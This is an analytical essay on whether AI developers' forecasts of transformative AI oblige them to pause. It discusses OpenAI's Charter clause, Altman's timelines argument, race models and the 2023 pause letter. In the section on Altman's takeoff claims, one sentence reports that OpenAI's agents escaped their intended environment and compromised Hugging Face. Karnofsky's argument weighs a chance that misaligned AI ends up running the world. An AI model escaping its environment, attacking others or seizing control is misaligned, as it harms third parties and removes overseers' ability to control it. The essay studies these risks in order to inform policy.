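# Does an AI developer's duty to pause depend on when it expects transformative AI?

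## The question and the terms it needs

Several of the few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems publish estimates of when AI will be able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some of these estimates put that very soon. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away. He called it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield it. Anthropic kept building, and by November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was asking for slower progress while still describing a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in parentheses that if the company ever ceased to believe that it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

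Critics have pointed to the interests of the company asking for a slowdown. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if the warning is sincere, it is not obvious whether such a forecast obliges the developer who holds it to slow down or stop. Amodei's parenthesis hints at why. His stated ground for stopping is safety, and a developer can work out from a date how long it has left to prepare, but not whether a given system is safe.

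### Transformative AI, forecasts and readiness

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a great deal to judgment, the essay adds three more concrete descriptions, any one of which is enough. The AI could do, without human help, all the scientific work behind a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. Or an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition.

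Even so, Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. The everyday use of "transformative" probably adds to the confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that consulting firms already talk of AI transforming business, and that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. In the debate over pausing, the word refers to change on that larger scale.

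Developers mostly prefer narrower terms for roughly the same thing. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be looser than AGI, so a system that excelled in only a few important fields could count. Transformative AI could therefore come before AGI, and two companies may give different dates because they are predicting different milestones.

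A forecast, or timeline, is a developer's estimate of when such AI will exist. It is most useful when it gives a probability by a date. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%. Amodei's forecast is harder to test, because he says that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years but might also take much longer. He gives no probability for the early date, and almost no course of events would refute the forecast. He concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as expected, but says that one has to plan anyway.

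Readiness is how well technical safeguards, laws and institutions can handle the AI that people expect. These develop at different speeds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei contrasted the several years the US Congress can take to act with the "year or two" in which powerful AI might arrive.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, could shorten the time further. It is "full" when the process no longer needs people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company as partway there: as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase, while people still chose most of the goals. The essay calls full recursive self-improvement possible but not inevitable, and warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

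### What exactly stops

A pause is a halt to training or improving more capable models, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the rate of improvement without halting it, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that it does not mean halting model training. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car, at least until there is a way to turn the engine off.

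People also use "slowing down" for three acts that do quite different things.

A company that delays a release has already built the model. Outsiders can't misuse it through the company's products, but someone could still steal it, and the staff can still use it, including to write the code for its successor. Where AI does much of the research, a developer could withhold every new model from the public without slowing its own progress.

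Delaying a training run goes further, because the more capable model does not yet exist. Anthropic did this in 2026, as Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During a delay, however, researchers can still find better methods and data centres can still grow. This may create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that makes progress jump once the delay ends.

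Halting research would also cut off the better methods. It is the least selective of the three acts, since it could stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for. In the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, raises the problem that regimes that shut down nearly all AI development can fail to leave room for work on making AI safe.

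A unilateral pause is one that a single developer makes while its competitors continue. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions. A developer with a lead, meaning time in hand over the next competitor, can use that time to work on safety and stay in front, but only until the lead runs out. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer without enough of a lead has to drop out of the race, and the remaining companies go on creating the danger. Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory is achievable immediately but "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it mainly changes who is in front.

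### A promise, a moral duty and a legal duty

"Obliged to pause" can mean that the company said it would. US Senator Bernie Sanders quoted three such commitments in a letter to the companies that made them, which Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The same year, OpenAI committed to halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. As Sanders quotes them, none of the three includes a date. A company that expected transformative AI next spring could continue development without breaking any of them, provided that its safeguards were good enough for the models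 it had.

A moral duty would bind the company even if it had promised nothing. It rests on what the company is doing to other people, most of whom have no say, and the company can't get rid of it by rewriting its policy.

The third possibility is a legal duty of care. Negligence depends, roughly, on whether someone could have foreseen a harm and whether they took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A developer that has published warnings of catastrophe would struggle to convince a court that the catastrophe was unforeseeable. But AI-specific legislation offers little guidance on what reasonable care requires. Amodei describes the laws that Anthropic backed in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He proposes that government should also be able to block a model's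 deployment, but even that power would apply to releases, not to training. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarks that no law explicitly stops a company from letting a self-improvement loop run indefinitely. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified the developer's case for safety, which he calls vastly more than companies need to do today.

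So the promises depend on capabilities and safeguards, and the law so far mostly requires disclosure. If a forecast by itself creates a duty to pause, that duty is most likely moral.

### Jackson's doctor

How can a forecast create a duty when it may be wrong? Moral philosophers have a standard example from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), which Benjamin Kiesewetter's *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) retells. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

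Jill should give drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If a full cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and the patient's death −1,000, then A is worth about 8, while a blind choice between B and C is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. Given all the facts, the best act is to give whichever of B and C is the cure, so trying to do what is in fact best would rule out A, the only responsible choice. A rule of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best would also rule out A, since A has no chance of being best. Jill can reach the right choice by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

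Derek Parfit distinguished three senses of "wrong" that are needed for this case, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets them out. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true, and in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the beliefs supported by the evidence were true. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore deny that the agent's viewpoint settles what she ought to do. They hold that Jill ought to give the real cure, whichever it is, though nobody could blame her for giving A. Kiesewetter replies that this leaves Jill with nothing to guide her. That seems right, and a developer deciding whether to start a training run is in the same position.

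The example shows why a forecast can matter morally even if it proves wrong. Suppose a developer sincerely sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophic AI within two years and takes no precautions. If the two years pass without catastrophe, the forecast may have been mistaken, but the developer was still wrong to ignore it, just as a lucky guess between B and C would not have made Jill a good doctor. The developer also can't defend itself by saying that carrying on will probably be fine.

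Kiesewetter objects that a purely belief-relative duty lets people escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. Among AI developers, such a duty would put the heaviest burden on a company that publishes an alarming forecast and none on a rival that dismisses the same evidence. An evidence-relative duty would apply equally to both, and the first company's forecast would count as a sign of what the evidence supports rather than as the source of the duty.

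We can't assume from Jackson's example that a pause is like drug A, the safe second-best. Jill knows that A won't kill anyone, whereas a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to someone more reckless, and any pause delays whatever medical benefits AI would bring. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build AI first implies that stopping could be one of the dangerous drugs. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over which option, if any, is safe.

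### Four roles for a forecast

One use of a forecast in these arguments is as a trigger for stopping. A developer commits in advance to halt or change course once it expects transformative AI within a set number of years. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A forecast is a poor trigger when it comes to who adjudicates, because the company that would lose out by stopping usually also makes the estimate, and a small change in a definition or a probability can push back the expected date.

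A more modest use of a forecast is to estimate how much preparation time is left. If adequate safeguards need four more years of work and transformative AI is forecast in two, the developer is two years short. A two-year pause would make up the difference if work on safeguards continued throughout. Carlsmith makes his basic case for restraint this way, arguing that safety work takes time at each stage of development, even when AI does most of it. This kind of estimate shows how much more time a developer needs, but not that a pause is the best way to get it.

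The same short forecast can also be a reason to hurry. Carlsmith considers a race between two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%; if the other does, it is 60%. If your rival will rush whatever you do, there is a strong case for rushing too, since coming first lowers the risk and leaves you in charge if things go well. But if both hold back, the risk falls to 10%. If extinction is worth 0 and survival on your own terms is worth 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value you place on the shared world that follows. Mutual restraint is the better choice if you value that world at more than five-ninths. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other will, and to rush if the other rushes.

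The expected date of transformative AI affects that calculation only indirectly. A short forecast leaves less time to reach an agreement, which makes each side more likely to assume that the other will rush. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes the result as intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Finally, a forecast may be irrelevant once someone can measure capabilities directly. A capability threshold is a measured ability of a model, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, that triggers a safeguard or a halt. The trigger applies even if the developer expected the model to take another five years to reach the threshold. This approach depends on tests that can keep up with the models. The evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview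 at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Developers also still need a forecast to decide when to start preparing for a threshold, because safeguards that take two years to build must be started two years before a test shows they are needed.

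## How OpenAI used forecasts in 2018 and 2023

In 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with another developer if that developer came close to building AGI first. It chose a forecast as the trigger, so a near predicted date could oblige OpenAI to stand aside. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world would be safest if AGI arrived soon, so long as the systems that came after it improved slowly.

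### The promise to stop and assist

The promise is part of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that the company first published in April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions.

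This is not quite a pause, because OpenAI would stop competing but help the rival continue, and AGI might come no later than before. With no competitor close behind, the rival would be under less pressure and have a longer lead to spend on safety work. Until the trigger applies, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

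OpenAI did not say who should make the forecast. The rival knows most about its own unreleased models, but it may exaggerate to please investors or keep quiet to protect its secrets. By default OpenAI decides, and it has the most to lose from deciding that the rival meets the test. Public statements do little to settle the question. For example, Amodei's forecast of one to two years falls inside the Charter's window, but without a probability nobody can tell whether it meets the better-than-even test.

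Whether OpenAI should stop can also depend on a difference of two percentage points in a forecast, and no one can forecast AGI that precisely. Suppose a forecaster gives the rival the same chance of success in each of the next two years. At 30% a year, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and OpenAI should stop, whereas at 28% a year it is 1 − 0.72² = 48%, and OpenAI may carry on.

The words "before we do" make the promise hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI gave itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave Anthropic 55%, both would be inside the window, but OpenAI could argue that it expected to arrive first and so did not have to help. Anthropic might reverse the two estimates. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a close race, but the promise is easiest to apply when a rival is far ahead.

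Someone must also judge whether the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter contains no test for either. Anthropic is the obvious candidate in 2026, but *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that Altman expressed this doubt in November. Altman has an interest in the answer, but some insiders are no more reassuring. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

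The promise never applies if no project is safe enough to deserve help, however close AGI is. That may be right, since helping a reckless rival could be worse than competing with it. But it also means the promise requires nothing of OpenAI when nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is when the case for a pause is strongest.

"Success" presumably means building AGI, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is unclear from this definition whether a system that could do most office work but not wire a house would qualify. The company has also used other definitions. In 2023 Altman described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, which may be a different milestone with a different date.

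OpenAI could therefore avoid the trigger by giving a later date for its rival or an earlier one for itself. According to Axios, OpenAI's leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI around the release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can come close to it first, so the promise no longer applies. For years the company also had a commercial reason to announce AGI early. Willison recounts that under OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed. That provision appeared to end in April 2026.

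### Whether the promise still stands

Microsoft's investment had already called the promise into question in 2019. According to a New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, and he later recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. OpenAI could still have lent a rival staff or computing power, but Microsoft could now have vetoed a merger, the most complete form of help.

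The clause came up again in 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the new company use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but said the commitment isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

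80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* summarises a later interview with one of those lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, as saying that the commitment "remains binding". The two positions are compatible if what makes the commitment binding is OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, who can go to court over them. But it is hard to see what a court would enforce, because the commitment's stated trigger is only an example and its details depend on further agreements that nobody has written.

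People with divided loyalties would make the decision. Under the 2025 agreements, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' losses, when they decide safety and security issues. It is unclear whether joining a rival counts as such an issue. The nonprofit that controls the company is supposed to hold it to the mission, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

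In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles, which don't include stop-and-assist. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That sounds more like a pause than the Charter's promise does. It also no longer depends on a forecast, because OpenAI would proceed once the problems were sufficiently solved. But Altman doesn't commit OpenAI to help anyone, and he doesn't say how to tell when such a period has begun.

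Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) treated the document as a new version of the Charter, and OpenAI named the five principles as the guide to its work in its June 2026 public policy agenda. But the Charter was still on the company's website in August with the clause unchanged, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise or acted on it.

OpenAI needs only one of the conditions to fail, and Altman's professed doubt about Anthropic's safety would be enough. It is still easy to argue that the conditions have been met. Altman said in an interview in India in 2026 that AGI was close, according to the blog report *Sam Altman: 'The World Is Not Prepared' for What's Coming in AI*. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious developer.

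Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would carry out the commitment. The principles that Altman published five months later contain no answer. By 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also credited commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The Charter had expressed concern about the effects of competition in the late stages of AGI development.

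### Altman's grid

Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT, presents the Charter's clause as one of the safeguards that align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman also separates the question of how soon AGI will arrive from the question of how fast "takeoff" will be, meaning how quickly the first AGI leads to much more powerful systems. AGI could arrive sooner or later, and takeoff could be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Readers discussed this passage at length on the forum LessWrong, in *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

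| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Little time before AGI, more time after it; Altman's safest case | Little time before or after |
| **AGI late** | The most time overall | Long preparation, then a sudden jump |

It seems odd to choose the top left, where AGI comes soon and takeoff is slow. If takeoff is slow either way, a later AGI gives people just as much time afterwards and more time beforehand. The argument must be that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time after AGI is valuable enough to justify giving up some of the time before it.

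The main reason Altman gave was the compute overhang that can build up while AI development waits. The argument is roughly that chips get better and cheaper whether or not anyone is training AGI. If developers build AGI as soon as the world has enough computing power, the first system will be expensive to run. Its owner can't quickly make millions of copies or train a far larger successor because the chips don't exist yet, and the wait for more chips slows the takeoff.

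If all AI developers paused for ten years while chipmakers carried on, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much computing power by the end. One LessWrong commenter suggested that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first developer to build AGI could use all the spare capacity at once, and society would have little time to react.

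Altman also thought coordination would be easier if timelines were shorter. In 2023 only a few companies, all Western, were near the frontier, and several took the risks seriously. A later group of developers might be larger, more international and less careful. Altman believed that people learn about safety mainly by working with capable systems, and he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wrote that a gradual transition would let institutions adapt while the stakes were still fairly low.

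These claims imply that a halt adds time now but removes time later. Suppose each month of a halt today removes half a month later, because the unused chips speed up progress once work resumes. A one-year halt then adds 12 months with today's systems and removes six with much more capable ones. The halt is worthwhile if a month now does more than half as much good as a month later. Defenders of Altman's position think late months are worth far more, since researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems directly and legislators mostly respond to technology that already exists.

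### The case for slowing down

Two months before Altman's essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace asked why people who feared that AI would kill everyone so rarely considered trying to slow it down. One reason was that they assumed an arms race, in which anyone who holds back loses.

Grace tested that assumption with a simple game. Building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units. In this version it always pays to build. Grace then added a 50% chance that, if anybody builds, both players lose everything. Your average result now depends on what the other player does:

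| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best to copy the other, as in Carlsmith's race between two countries. With the same stakes, building is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Grace invented these numbers and doesn't claim they describe the real world. The game doesn't include the date of AGI, so a developer who knows only that AGI is two years away can't tell whether racing is wise.

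In a more detailed model, Grace let each developer divide its effort between safety and capabilities, with half of one developer's safety work also benefiting the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A developer that moves from no safety work to full safety work lowers its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Full safety work is still the better choice in the model, because it brings the rival, who will now win, halfway to full safety. This result depends heavily on the rival using the shared safety work. Grace calls the models flawed, but they show that "we must race because they are racing" needs more support than it usually gets.

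Grace also thought that even a short delay was worthwhile, because safety research continues in the meantime, public opinion can shift quickly, and a year of geopolitical change may allow agreements that looked impossible before. People already hold back valuable technologies out of caution, as with human cloning and much medical research.

Grace was less certain about the idea that speed itself brings safety. Fast progress now might be smoother, and a developer that can slow down only by a limited amount might sensibly save it for the end. Grace found these arguments plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and knew of no decisive analysis. Grace's stronger argument was that slowing a dangerous technology is good on most views of the world, whereas speeding it up is good only if a particular theory is correct, and could be terrible if it isn't. The burden of proof therefore seems to fall on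 those who favor speeding up. Altman's theory also requires the speed of takeoff to depend a good deal on when developers start, but that speed may depend mostly on the technology.

### What happened to the overhang

One LessWrong commenter questioned whether early AGI would reduce the overhang at all, pointing out that developers in 2023 were nowhere near the limit of the computing power they could buy. AGI built then could still be scaled up a lot, which is itself an overhang. The discussion that followed showed that "AGI in ten years" can mean two things. Developers may work on a hard problem for ten years, using more computing power all the time, or they may stop for ten years and then finish quickly. Only stopping leaves a large stock of unused computing power. Altman's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid stopping and restarting than to want AGI soon.

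Altman later sought money for chip manufacturing, and another commenter asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would help produce more chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* makes the same objection at greater length, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. OpenAI put its commitments at about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing a total of around $1.4 trillion over the years.

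Moving early was supposed to use up spare computing power before it accumulated. But if developers are buying chips as fast as factories can make them and using them immediately, hardly any spare stock remains, so there is no longer an overhang to justify hurrying. Several commenters suspected that the overhang argument had been a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway.

A defender can reply that the spending makes a pause more dangerous. If a pause stopped training but not construction, builders would keep finishing data centres, and the pause would end with far more idle capacity than anyone expected in 2023. This is a serious objection to that kind of pause. But OpenAI helped create the danger and keeps adding to it, so it can't treat the danger as an outside fact that excuses it from pausing. It could also reduce the danger by halting construction.

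Later events have weakened the coordination argument too. One LessWrong commenter thought that short timelines might help developers coordinate, but only if they were trying to, and that releasing ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. Another replied that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4, its next major model, partly to avoid speeding things up. Such a delay shows some willingness to hold back, but a few months for one model is small compared with a trillion dollars of computing power.

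### Opposite duties from the same date

In 2018, OpenAI's Charter held that OpenAI should stand aside if a trustworthy rival was close to building AGI. In 2023, Altman used the prospect of AGI arriving soon to justify continuing. Both positions concern AGI being near, so the forecast cannot explain why they differ. The Charter rests on the premises that competition leaves too little time for safety, that a rival can be good enough to trust, and that it matters more for AGI to be safe than for OpenAI to build it. Altman's essay adds that hardware keeps improving during a halt, that developers learn safety best from their most capable systems, and that the present developers are easier to coordinate than their successors would be. Someone who accepted the Charter's premises but rejected Altman's would want OpenAI to stop well before a rival was two years from AGI.

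The positions do not strictly contradict each other. Altman wrote that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", partly so that society has time to adapt. Combined with the Charter, this gives a plan to go quickly while AI is weak, then slow down or stand aside when AGI is close. The plan depends on someone announcing that AGI is close, which will cost whoever does so a great deal of money. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that means to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later point. He worried that OpenAI would wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

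Altman has since made something close to that announcement. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote in a 2025 essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. In the Indian interview, he reportedly said takeoff was going faster than he had first expected. By OpenAI's 2023 reasoning, a fast takeoff is the dangerous kind, so the time to slow down has come. OpenAI did pause parts of its development in the summer of 2026, but it did so because its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face, not because of a forecast.

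## The 2023 calls for a pause and the claim that the world was not ready

Altman wrote in February 2023 that "at some point" the most advanced AI projects might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. A month later, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, quoted him and added, "That point is now."

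### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, so no company was being asked to stop while its competitors carried on. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose it. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on sale.

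The letter gives no date for AGI, so someone who thought transformative AI was 40 years away could have signed it. It calls for a pause on the grounds that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and that not even the people building these systems could understand or reliably control them. It also objects to leaving decisions about jobs, propaganda and the control of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders".

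The pause's six-month length is harder to explain. During those months, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power, an auditing industry and liability rules. Nobody could have finished all that by September 2023. If the purpose of the pause was to develop the protocols, it should have lasted until they worked.

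Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter within about a week, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The total eventually reached 31,810, but no laboratory paused. Political interest grew but didn't last. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) places the peak of hopes for strict regulation a few months after the letter, around the British government's AI Safety Summit. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

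Even people who wanted a pause had doubts about the six-month version. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, hosted a week-long debate on pausing. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander called it a "watered-down compromise" that people had signed to show support for something else. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the companies could have complied without changing their plans. When the pause ended, the situation would have been the same as before, except that chips would have improved and any developer that ignored the pause would have caught up.

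The institute has since dropped the fixed period. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### Karnofsky's argument

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI opened this subject, published *We're Not Ready*, which based the argument on a forecast that the letter had left out. The argument runs roughly as follows.

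1. There is a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years.
2. If people develop it that soon, on something like the present course, there is a more than 10% chance that misaligned AI ends up running the world.
3. Sufficient protective measures can't realistically be ready in a few years. Good enough information security could take years to build, and nobody can put a date on the breakthroughs that alignment needs.
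4. The best models of 2023 were already advanced enough to teach researchers a great deal, and a modestly larger one might pose a catastrophic risk.
5. So the world should pause now, if everyone could be brought to agree.

Karnofsky's two probabilities together imply a chance of more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% that misaligned AI takes over within roughly that period, though he does not multiply them himself. He puts the second anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the product could be several times larger. Like Jackson's doctor, he is weighing a bad outcome by its probability, so the argument can work even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

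The fourth step explains why Karnofsky wanted to pause in 2023 and not earlier. He writes that he had not held this view a few years before, when a pause would have left researchers with much less to study. The fourth step also explains why he would stop training and not just releases. If someone stole a model and spread it, others could keep making it more capable with better fine-tuning or new tools, so a model that seemed safe when it was trained might become dangerous later.

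The pause Karnofsky describes is much broader than the institute's. It would cover general improvements to AI beyond the current state of the art, manufacturing the chips most useful for large training runs, and developing new algorithms that would contribute to either. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would start again before anyone went beyond that distance. He thought it plausible that the pauses and the small steps between them should take "decades or more" in total. The near date is his reason for starting now, but when the pause ends depends on understanding the risk, not on the date.

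### From the world to one company

Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", but he was unsure about a pause that covered only some countries or kinds of work. A ban on large training runs, for instance, might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build up a compute overhang. He thought rules with enough loopholes would amount to an honour system, under which the most careful people would leave AI development and the least careful would race ahead.

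He judged two hypothetical American policies differently because their details differed, though the forecast was the same in each case. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress, with broad public support and no fixed end, would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement, because it would signal to other countries that the danger was serious. He thought a pause imposed by executive orders, which the next president would probably reverse, would be bad. He held both opinions with low confidence.

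A pause by a single company is the most partial kind. If the leading company is six months ahead, it can delay the first dangerous system by at most six months, however long it stops, because a competitor will have built one by then. That delay is far too short if adequate protection is years away. Karnofsky made the case against stopping alone more fully in 2026. Some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. The company that paused would look alarmist, since there may be a long period when a developer can neither show that its systems are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. An offer to slow down is also more credible from a company that looks likely to win.

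In the same post, Karnofsky says that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, including for reasons other than its consequences, but that he can't specify those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in advance. His caution about making such a promise is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the circumstances have arrived.

Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of what Anthropic should do. *We're Not Ready* begins by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety planning. He then led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards its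 models need, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. He described the biggest change as a move away from an implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

One reader asked in 2023 how far these interests explained his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. They can hardly explain his support for a worldwide halt to scaling and chipmaking, which would have cost both companies a great deal. They give much more reason to distrust the second half of his argument, which lets a single company carry on. But people who wanted strict regulation had reached the same conclusion independently. David Manheim, for example, proposed an agency to vet new models much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. In the comments on Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), he argued that a halt by one company or country would not be credible without assurances and would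 probably favour the least responsible developers.

If that is right, the forecast creates a duty for developers and governments acting together, but it is less clear what duty one company has when the others refuse. In 2023, Karnofsky had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy, but he did not want to be "even a small obstacle" if enough people came to support a pause. A company that held his beliefs would have a duty at least not to stand in the way, which would rule out lobbying against a pause it thought the world needed.

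### Pausing when a test says so

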